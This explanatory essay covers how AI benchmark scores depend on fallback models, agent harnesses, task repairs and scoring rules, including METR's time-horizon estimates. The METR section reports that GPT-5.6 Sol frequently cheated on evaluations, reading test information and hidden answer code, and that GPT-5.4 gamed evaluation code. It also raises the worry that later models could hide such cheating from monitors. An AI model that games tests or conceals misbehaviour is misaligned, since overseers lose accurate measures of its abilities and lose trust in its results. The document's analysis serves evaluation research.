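| Model and test | Fallback answers count | Fallback answers count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.18%, 2nd place | 55.56%, 94th place |
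| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |

The overall score barely changes, but the science score falls sharply. About 40% of the correct science answers credited to Fable 5 depended on Opus 4.8. The lower science score doesn't measure Fable 5's knowledge of science either, because it counts questions the model never got to answer as mistakes. The two scores imply that its accuracy on the questions it answered alone is between 89% and 100%. Those questions exclude most of the biology, so this accuracy can't be compared with another model's score on the full set.

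Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, avoided this problem by comparing all the models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without the fallback. Fable 5 solved 22.8% of these and GPT-5.5 solved 23.8%. On all tasks, with the fallback included, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%, so GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead either way.

### Fugu and the choice between models and services

Fugu, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, further complicates the question of which model is scored, because other companies' models do much of its work. It is a language model trained to direct other models, though the user sees only one. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes how Fugu picks models for each request, gives them instructions and combines or checks their output.

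Sakana AI says that Fugu Ultra, the stronger version of Fugu, stands "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. Akshita Singh's *Fugu vs GLM-5.2 vs Mythos* compares the published scores. Fugu Ultra leads Mythos Preview by 95.5% to 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a gap of about two questions, and by 82.1% to 80.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It trails by 73.7% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test. Where both Anthropic models had a score, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* used the higher one, which favored its rivals. It also compared Fugu with the models that Fugu directs, which is the better test of what the coordination adds.

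People who want to know how good a particular model is should score it alone. A blended score credits the model with work done by its fallback. On ProgramBench, Fable 5's fallback rate was 100%, so a blended score would measure only Opus 4.8. A service can also change while keeping its name. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that Fable 5's score on the coding test APEX-SWE fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%, after Anthropic withdrew the model and brought it back with a stricter cybersecurity classifier.

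Buyers, however, need scores for the service. They cannot get Fable 5 without its classifiers, so a score without them would repeat the problem with Llama 4 and o3, where the published number described something the public could not use. Buyers also have little reason to care how many models produced an answer if the price and waiting time are acceptable. But a leaderboard that scores services has to apply the same rule to every entry. If it lets Fable 5 fall back on Opus 4.8, it should also list Fugu and any open model paired with a stronger fallback.

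Arena, by contrast, has narrowed its rules on which systems it lists. It has accepted services since at least March 2024, when LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran it, named Google's Bard and GPT-4 with web browsing as examples. In 2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed systems built on other companies' models if they disclosed every model they used, stayed unchanged while listed and carried a "third-party" label. The later rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allow only "first-party foundation models", though these can still qualify through a public service such as the Gemini app. That wording appears to exclude Fugu but could allow Fable 5 with its fallback, since Anthropic made both models.

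## Which agent software runs the model: the coding scores of September 2026

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each launched a model with a table of scores, and the tables gave different scores for models that had been on sale for weeks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Anthropic reported 75.4% for Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 68.3%. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3%. Unlike in the Llama 4 case, both companies were reporting scores for the same model, but they had tested it in different ways or taken its scores from different sources.

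### Four launch scores on DeepSWE

All four companies published a score on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software-engineering tasks. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, listed the four scores together and warned that they did not come from one controlled experiment. The table below adds two older models and the scores that Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* report for other companies' models.

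| Model | Its developer's figure | Figure in rivals' tables |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 75.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 74.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 73.7% | 73.8% (OpenAI) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 67.4% | 67.4% (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 72.7% | 73.0% (Meta) |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | probably 68.8% | 74.0% (Meta), 73.7% (OpenAI) |

The company Datacurve runs DeepSWE and its public leaderboard. According to the benchmark's page on Harbor, a hub for agent benchmarks, every score on the leaderboard comes from mini-SWE-agent, a small harness that works with any model. Datacurve makes four attempts at each task and reports pass@1. Epoch AI says Datacurve counts an attempt as failed if the agent runs out of time or exceeds the amount of text it can handle, but does not count faults at the company serving the model.

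Meta's figure is the easiest to compare with the board's. Meta ran Muse Spark in mini-SWE-agent and took its rivals' scores from Datacurve, according to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing* (2026) and a companion article. But Datacurve's board did not yet list Meta's result on 4 September, so the figure was self-reported. It also came from a "max reasoning" setting that customers could not use on launch day, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported.

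Google also took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from the board, according to Marie. Anthropic made five attempts per task at maximum effort, but its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 does not name the harness. OpenAI does not name one for DeepSWE either. It says only that it tested its models in its research environment or through its API, and that it reports each model's highest score at any effort setting. Picking the best of several settings tends to raise a score slightly by luck alone, much as Meta's choice among private variants did on LMArena.

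The top three scores span 1.7 points, or about two tasks out of 113, which is too little to rank them. Fable 5.1 is 6 to 8 points behind them, and some of that gap may come from how Anthropic ran the test. LLM Reference, a site that logs benchmark results, lists a DeepSWE score of 68.8% from Anthropic dated 24 July, the day Opus 5 came out. If that score is for Opus 5, as the date suggests, the model scored about 5 points lower in Anthropic's set-up than in Datacurve's, and Fable 5.1 would trail it by 1.4 points when Anthropic tested both. The gap is 6.3 points in OpenAI's table, which uses Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.1 and what looks like Datacurve's figure for Opus 5.

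Anthropic blamed the grading for some of Fable 5.1's failures. DeepSWE's hidden tests are often written for one particular solution, and Anthropic found they rejected some valid code that did more than the task required, such as checking inputs. Anthropic did not count how often this happened, so nobody can adjust the score for it.

### The conflicts over Opus 5

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks, each with several checkpoints. The usual headline number is the partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint reached. Opus 5's partial score is 75.4%, but Anthropic also reports that the model completed every checkpoint on 39.6% of tasks.

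| | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | August release with later fixes, some by Anthropic | August release, offline tasks only | "OSWorld 2.0" |
| Company's new model | 77.9% (Fable 5.1) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | 66.9% (Muse Spark 1.3) |
| Opus 5 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 65.7% | 62.7% |

Anthropic had found faults in the set-up and grading of some tasks, reported them to the benchmark's creators and tested on the repaired version. It reran its own older models on that version and warned that the results were not comparable with earlier ones. OpenAI rejected the repaired version in a footnote and used the creators' own score for Opus 5, produced with the official settings. Both choices are reasonable, because broken tasks measure nothing, but scores from a test repaired by one company aren't comparable with others until everyone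 else adopts the repairs. According to Marie, Google copied Anthropic's 75.4% directly. If Google ran its own model on the unrepaired tasks, the comparison would have put that model at a disadvantage.

Opus 5 appears in all three launch tables, so the new models can be compared by how far they score above or below it. Fable 5.1 is 2.5 points above Opus 5 in Anthropic's table, and GPT-6 Astra is 2.4 points above it in OpenAI's, so the two new models look about equal, even though Fable 5.1's published score is more than 5 points higher. Muse Spark 1.3 is 1.4 points below Opus 5 in Meta's table. This method assumes that the gaps between models stay the same from one set-up to another. As a rough check, GPT-5.6 Sol is 4.5 points below Opus 5 in OpenAI's table and 5.6 points below it in Meta's.

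The AutomationBench conflict is much larger, and different tasks probably explain most of it. The benchmark's creator, Zapier, scores its leaderboard on a private set of tasks, and Anthropic took its 26.9% from that leaderboard. Meta used 600 tasks and ran all the models at maximum effort, according to IntuitionLabs' *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 Multimodal Reasoning Evaluation Guide* (2026). If those were the public tasks, they may be easier. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rises similarly, from 19.6% in Anthropic's table to 46.7% in Meta's.

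Comparing raw scores across these two tables is misleading. Muse Spark 1.3's 49.6% in Meta's table would make it look better at office workflows than GPT-6 Astra, which has 41.4% in OpenAI's. But Muse Spark is slightly behind Opus 5 in Meta's table, while Astra is 14.5 points ahead of Opus 5 in OpenAI's, which repeats the 26.9% score for Opus 5.

### What a harness controls

The harness turns a model's text into actions, such as running a command, and controls what the model reads next. It also sets the prompts, tools and limits and, as Marie points out, the rules for retries and the way long histories are handled. The September documents contain examples of nearly all of these changing a score.

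Instructions to the model can affect its score on FrontierCode, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge without human edits. The test fails any change to a file outside the task's scope. Anthropic noticed that Fable 5.1 lost points at high effort by making small edits nobody had asked for, and that an instruction to be brief reduced these edits. Anthropic ran the reported test without that instruction. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to avoid "unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity". It disclosed this message and described it as similar to part of its product's normal instructions. Astra scored 64.5%, Fable 5.1 63.6% and the older Fable 5 64.9%. OpenAI gives no score for Astra without the message, and Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is small enough that the message could account for it.

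Tools can have a far larger effect. On Chartography, a test of reading unusual charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% when it could only look at the image and 86.2% when it could also run code and crop the picture. The form of the input matters too. On a set of questions about old US Treasury documents, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic gave it the extracted text. Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, scored 57.9% when Databricks, which created the test, gave it the documents as images.

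Long tasks can fill a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Many harnesses then replace the earlier text with a summary, which can leave out why an attempted repair failed. Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, now has an experimental feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search the earlier text. A harness with neither feature may have to stop, which counts as a failure on DeepSWE's leaderboard.

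Limits on time or steps can cut off a model before it reaches a solution. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 recent security flaws in Chrome's code engine. The model scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% with looser limits. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times the first figure and 3.4 times the second. OpenAI shows the 5.5% in its table and describes it in a footnote as an artefact of the limit.

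Finally, a harness may crash or return nothing. The public leaderboard for Toolathlon, a test of using office and web tools, counts such runs as failures, including 11 of Claude Opus 4.8's 324 attempts. The model scored 76.2% on the leaderboard and 79.9% with Anthropic's own harness, which did not lose these runs. Excluding the empty runs removes most of the difference, and Anthropic attributes the rest to chance.

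Epoch AI measured the combined effect by running the same models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder reports that the choice of harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Both effects are much larger than the six-point spread Epoch AI saw between settings on GPQA-Diamond.

The company serving the model can affect the score as much as the harness does. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a gap of 23 points on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own API implementation and standard interfaces. Epoch AI traced errors at providers to causes such as truncated answers, token limits lower than advertised and settings that never reached the model. New models were affected most, so scores from launch week are the least reliable.

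### Repaired tasks and switched harnesses on Terminal-Bench

Some changes to a test affect every model, and others affect only one. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, measured both kinds on Terminal-Bench. The researchers checked the 89 tasks of version 2.0 with automated tests and an AI reviewer, and found defects in 28. Some instructions were too specific, some graders were too loose, and some tasks had broken because outside software had changed since the release. The researchers repaired the tasks and released the corrected benchmark as version 2.1.

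Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points after the repairs, but the ranking hardly changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. This measure, Spearman's coefficient, is

ρ = 1 − 6D / (n³ − n)

where n is the number of agents and D is the sum of their squared changes in place. With 19 agents, 0.958 gives a D of about 48, which is what would result if 12 agents each moved two places and the rest stayed put. The ranking is therefore stable enough to tell strong agents from weak ones, but it may not settle who comes first.

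Switching the harness had a much larger effect. When the researchers moved an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus-2, a harness that runs any model, its accuracy on the repaired tasks fell by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when they allowed more time per task, so the model could still solve the problems in Terminus-2 but often ran out of time. Such a loss probably doesn't matter to someone who wants to know what a model can do, but it does matter to someone paying for an agent that has to finish in an hour.

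Ranks are safer to compare than scores when a change affects every model, as repairs to the tasks do. DeepSWE (2026), the benchmark's own post about version 1.1, reports that the order of models stayed close to the original after the grading changed. But ranks are not safer if one company switches harness and its rivals do not, since a 30-point change could move a model from the top of a table to the bottom. Ranks also don't show how small a lead is. On DeepSWE, two tasks separated first, second and third place.

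The latest version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, has longer time limits, and Anthropic found that harness differences now matter less. Anthropic measured a score of 52.3% for Opus 5, and the public leaderboard had 51.8%. Both used Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, so their agreement shows that the test is repeatable but is little evidence of how other harnesses affect scores. Scores also differ greatly between versions. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 88.8% on version 2.1, which Meta used in its launch table, and 37.3% on version 4.0, which the other three companies used.

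### One harness for all or each developer's best

Datacurve's convention of running every model in mini-SWE-agent has clear advantages. Any gap between two models comes from the models or from how well they suit that harness, and outsiders can repeat the test. No company gets credit for clever software around its model, or for having spent longer tuning that software. Marie notes that SWE-agent, an early coding harness, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points. A reader who did not know about the harness would have mistaken the gain for progress in the model.

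The drawback of a common harness is that it suits some models better than others. According to a Meta statement that Willison quotes, Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with its own harness, Muse Code, so that the two would perform best when paired. Testing such a model in mini-SWE-agent may understate the performance customers get. A developer whose model happens to suit the plain harness also gains an advantage that disappears when each model runs in its developer's own product.

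Testing each model in its developer's best harness avoids this, measures something people can buy, and is the fairer test of a claim about coding products. But it makes it harder to tell why one model leads, and it rewards whoever spends most on set-up. Terminal-Bench results have used both conventions. For version 2.1, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash links to a leaderboard filtered to Terminus-2. For version 4.0, the public scores that Anthropic quotes come from running Claude in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

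Benchmarks that run every model in the same harness can still rank the models differently. CursorBench uses a real product, the coding editor Cursor, as its common harness. Fable 5.1 scored 73.4%, Opus 5 70.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 67.2%. FrontierSWE, a set of 34 very long tasks, uses a harness built by its owner, Proximal, and ranks the three models in the same order. On DeepSWE, however, Fable 5.1 is behind both of the others. Anthropic chose to report the two tests that its new model won, but the tests' owners ran them. The results make it hard to treat DeepSWE as the measure of coding ability in general.

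The September tables seemed to show which model is better at coding, and the better way to test that is to run every model in a common harness with generous time limits. For a purchase, it is better to test each product in its own harness and list the cost and time per task next to the score. The worst option is to test a company's new model in a carefully tuned harness and its rivals in a plain one. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI did this on DeepSWE, because it did not name its harness. Publishing scores from both a common harness and each product's own would be straightforward, since Datacurve's testing software can already run Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI as well as mini-SWE-agent.

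### When borrowing a rival's score is sound

In these tables, companies copied most of their rivals' scores from other sources. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* evaluation from February 2026 states that results for other companies' models are the providers' own figures unless otherwise noted. Marie found that the Gemini 3.8 Flash table follows the same rule, with exceptions for several public leaderboards. He also traced some of OpenAI's figures to Anthropic, because whole rows matched.

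Marie does not object to borrowing scores, and he is right. Developers know how to run their own models well, and a company that reruns a competitor's model has little reason to tune it. Reusing a score is sound when the task revision, harness, limits and grading are the same and the table names the source. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 row in OpenAI's table nearly meets these conditions. It takes Fable 5.1's 55.8% from Anthropic and Fable 5's 44.5% from the public leaderboard, but both scores come from runs in Claude Code, and Anthropic's own figure for Fable 5, 42.0%, is within the expected noise of the leaderboard's. OpenAI also borrowed scores that made its own model look worse. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, its table lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.2% and Fable 5.1 at 65.0%, the figure Anthropic had published.

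The scores in the BenchCAD row, from a test of writing code for mechanical parts, are less directly comparable. OpenAI tests on all 17,900 parts, while Anthropic uses a random 1,000 and made three small changes to the test, which OpenAI mentions in a footnote. These differences probably do not affect the order, because Anthropic has found that its sample gives nearly the same score as the full set, and GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 95.9% to 84.3%.

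Independent tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1 suggest that self-reported scores run a little high. Meta reported 88.8% for Muse Spark 1.3, level with OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 85% for Muse Spark at its second-highest setting, and IntuitionLabs lists an Artificial Analysis score of 86% at the highest setting. Vals AI had earlier measured 85.8% for Sol with its common harness. Both developers' figures are higher than the independent ones by a similar amount, so the two models are about level on either set of scores.

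Rerunning a rival's model avoids mismatched protocols but can change the result. OpenAI did such a rerun for HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical conversations, and used GPT-5.4 as the grader.

| Model | Anthropic's figure | OpenAI's rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 56.4% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, which is 2.5 points above the best Claude score in OpenAI's reruns and 0.1 points above the best in Anthropic's figures. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader, and all three Claude models scored higher in its tests than in OpenAI's, although the grader may not be the only difference. If OpenAI graded Astra the same way as in its reruns, they are the better comparison because one grader marked every model. A grader from a third company would be more convincing.

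## Whether cheating counts as failure: METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

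METR first times people doing the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions as the AI and asks them to finish as fast as they can, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person 2 hours and another 8 counts as 4 hours. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time the task took in quality checks.

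METR then runs the model on each task, usually six to eight times, and marks every run as a pass or a fail. The set it used for Sol has 228 tasks, which range from a second to more than 20 hours. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a probability. The fit finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

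The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Under the formula, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β, and solving for t gives

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, an 80% success rate makes 1/p − 1 equal to 0.25, and 0.25^(1/0.6) is about 0.099. The 80% horizon is therefore 12 × 0.099, or about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon. These numbers are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model in early 2026.

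The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long the task takes a person, and models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success varies from one task to another. When METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of similar length, the model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so someone who already knows the code would often be faster.

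### Three results from one set of runs

METR published its Sol results in June 2026 under three rules.

| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, under the standard rule, Sol is about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, Sol can do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work and is far ahead of Opus 4.6. The confidence interval for the standard result doesn't show how much the result depends on the counting rule, because it contains neither 71 nor 270.

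METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and several people then review the suspicious runs. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in ReAct, one of its usual harnesses. In some runs Sol obtained test information it was not supposed to see, and in one task it found hidden code that described the expected answer. METR thinks the harness's prompts and the tasks' wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

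The scoring rule matters so much because the longest tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. The table shows where the curve would cross 50% for a model that solves 90% of one-hour tasks, depending on how many 16-hour tasks it solves.

| Share of 16-hour tasks solved | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 40% | 10 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 30 hours |
| 70% | 91 hours |
| 80% | about 1,800 hours |

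Going from 40% to 50% adds six hours, while going from 70% to 80% adds about 1,700 hours. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the curve doesn't reach 50% within the data, so the estimate depends on extending the curve to untested task lengths. METR's set has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Two of the three estimates for Sol are far above that limit.

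Discarding the runs can also remove whole tasks from the data. Suppose METR runs a task six times, and the model solves it properly once, fails once and cheats four times. The success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are discarded and 83% if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats all six times, the rate is 0% if cheating counts as failure and 100% if it counts as success, but discarding the runs leaves no data for the task. This happened with several of the long tasks that would have been most useful for measuring where Sol's success falls off. Without them, METR could hardly rule out any horizon above 13 hours, and the interval stretched to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

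METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore believed that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

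That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than a direct measurement. OpenAI supplied the extra scores, and a model that had jumped ahead of the trend could not be detected by arguing from the trend. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

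An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, had shown the same problem on a smaller scale. Smith's AI-generated news article, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives its horizon as 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with the exploits counted. If those figures are right, the choice of rule changed GPT-5.4's result by a factor of 2.3 and Sol's by a factor of at least 24. Sol's higher rate of cheating may explain part of the increase, but the table above suggests that it is also because Sol was nearer the end of the task set, where a few extra successes have a much larger effect.

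### The case for each rule

Counting cheating as failure suits people who want the work done. If they ask for a program and get something that only passes the test, they still don't have the program they asked for. The rule also matches the human completion times, which measure how long people need to solve the tasks as intended.

But a model that cheated on a task may still have been able to solve it without cheating. It may have taken the shortcut because it was quicker, in which case counting the run as a failure underestimates the model's ability. This matters more in a safety test than in a product comparison, because underestimating a dangerous model is usually worse than overestimating it.

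The failure rule also applies only to cheating that testers catch. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught related internal incidents. METR would worry more about a later model that appeared to behave much better, in case training had taught it to avoid detection. Such a model could get a higher time horizon than Sol by cheating less visibly.

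Counting cheating as success also has some merit, because finding a flaw in a test environment takes skill, and that skill matters to anyone worried about what an AI agent might do to a computer system. But hours of human work are the wrong unit for measuring it. If a task takes a person 20 hours to solve but would take 30 minutes to cheat on, a model that cheats has not shown that it can do 20 hours of work. METR's figure of 270 hours is therefore not a time horizon in the intended sense.

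Discarding runs in which a model cheated treats them as missing data, like runs lost to a server crash. This is reasonable when cheating is rare, or when the discarded runs would have gone about as well as the others. Neither condition is likely to hold for Sol. A model has most to gain from cheating on tasks it cannot solve, so discarding those runs probably removes more that would have failed than would have succeeded, and makes the model look better than it is.

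If the testers have caught all the cheating, counting it as failure gives a lower limit on what the model would have scored without cheating, and counting it as success gives an upper limit. For Sol, the limits are 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours, a range too wide to be useful. Fixing the tasks and running them again would be better. METR had already done some of this when it built the current set, removing 15 tasks and updating 53 because they were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored, among other reasons. Clearer instructions about what is forbidden might also help, since METR thinks wording affects the cheating rate.

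### How other choices change the horizon

Three months before the Sol results, METR published a study of how much its estimates depended on the analysis. The study began with the error of up to 20% that METR had just corrected. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

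The study also tried several reasonable alternative analysis choices. These had the largest effect on the results for Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon and the one closest to the length of the longest tasks in the set.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12.0 hours |
| One slope for all models | about 8.4 hours |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
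| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5.3 hours |

The shape of the curve matters because the standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Real models occasionally fail them, and a few such failures make the fitted slope shallow. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the changed record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. In an earlier note, METR said that doing better on very hard tasks can similarly lower a model's 80% horizon, because two parameters are too few to fit both ends of the curve separately.

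Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the results on it. The method with one slope for all models did best. This is a good reason to prefer its estimate of 8.4 hours to the official 12, although several other methods, including the standard one, predicted almost as well.

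About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so models may have seen them in training. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from a few AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just very good at this kind of optimisation problem. If so, its horizon with public tasks included is not inflated by cheating, but those few tasks still account for nearly five hours of it.

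The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. When it introduced the task set, METR disclosed that only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more have human timings. The tasks listed as longest are likely to include many with overestimated lengths, which exaggerates the best models' time horizons.

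METR estimated the effect by adding extra random error to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon changed, and extending that relationship back to zero error. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the standard estimate by 36%. Extending a relationship beyond the data is risky, and METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60% for the leading models.

Every figure in the table lies within METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives that interval as 5 to 66 hours. But all the figures are below the official estimate of 12 hours, which suggests that the estimate was somewhat high. From the top of the table to the bottom, the choice of analysis changes the result by a factor of about 2.3, which is large but only a tenth as large as the effect of the cheating rule on Sol.

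### Why the trend is steadier than the horizons

METR's best-known chart plots models' time horizons against their release dates. Its main result is the doubling time, or how long it takes the leading models' horizon to double. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an outside reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation it tested, while the horizons themselves were much less stable.

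ErnestScribbler questioned METR's practice of treating the human time for each task as exact. Including the uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the successful times alone understate how hard those tasks are. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

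The doubling time can still be accurate despite such errors because many of them affect all models alike. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles too. On a logarithmic chart, all the points move up by the same distance, so the slope of the line through them, and therefore the doubling time, stays the same.

The trend is less reliable when an error or a convention affects some models more than others. METR saw this when it expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may also have introduced a bias of this kind by using more skilled people to time the harder tasks, but only METR's data could test this.

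How cheating is counted has the same uneven effect. METR published its results for GPT-5.4 and Sol 77 days apart. On the figures above, the horizon about doubled from GPT-5.4 to Sol if cheating counts as failure, which is the standard rule, and rose more than twentyfold if it counts as success. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

Fithian (2026) raises a different doubt about the scale in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get harder for AI in step with the logarithm of the time they take humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, a difference that a steady doubling time can hide because both are tenfold increases.

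Forecasts are even less certain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another outside reanalysis, fitted four reasonable models to the same data. The models fit past results equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

In November 2026, METR presented new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, which addresses the shortage of long tasks that made Sol so hard to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

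Those figures allow a rough check on Sol. A working week is about 40 hours, and OpenAI launched Astra about ten weeks after METR published its Sol results. Extending the trend back ten weeks from 40 hours gives about 26 hours. This can't replace a measurement, because the tasks have changed and the trend is only an average. But 26 hours is within the interval METR reported when counting cheating as failure, above the central estimate and far below 270 hours. That fits METR's judgement that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

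The update also included open-ended tasks that have no automatic test. METR's staff judged evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 nevertheless earned the grade "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. On another task, scoring philosophical arguments, models did worse than people. Human judges are harder to exploit than an automatic grader, but the result depends on how high a standard the judges set.

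### Exploits and tampering on Terminal-Bench

Coding leaderboards face the same choice as METR, with the added problem that outsiders submit the results and may themselves break the rules. Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line tasks, keeps the two kinds of misconduct apart. If a model exploits a loophole, for instance by finding the solution on the internet, that run scores zero. If the people submitting an agent alter the test in their favour or give the agent information about particular tasks, Terminal-Bench removes the whole submission and decides case by case whether they may try again. (It calls the model's behaviour "reward hacking" and reserves the word "cheating" for the submitters.)

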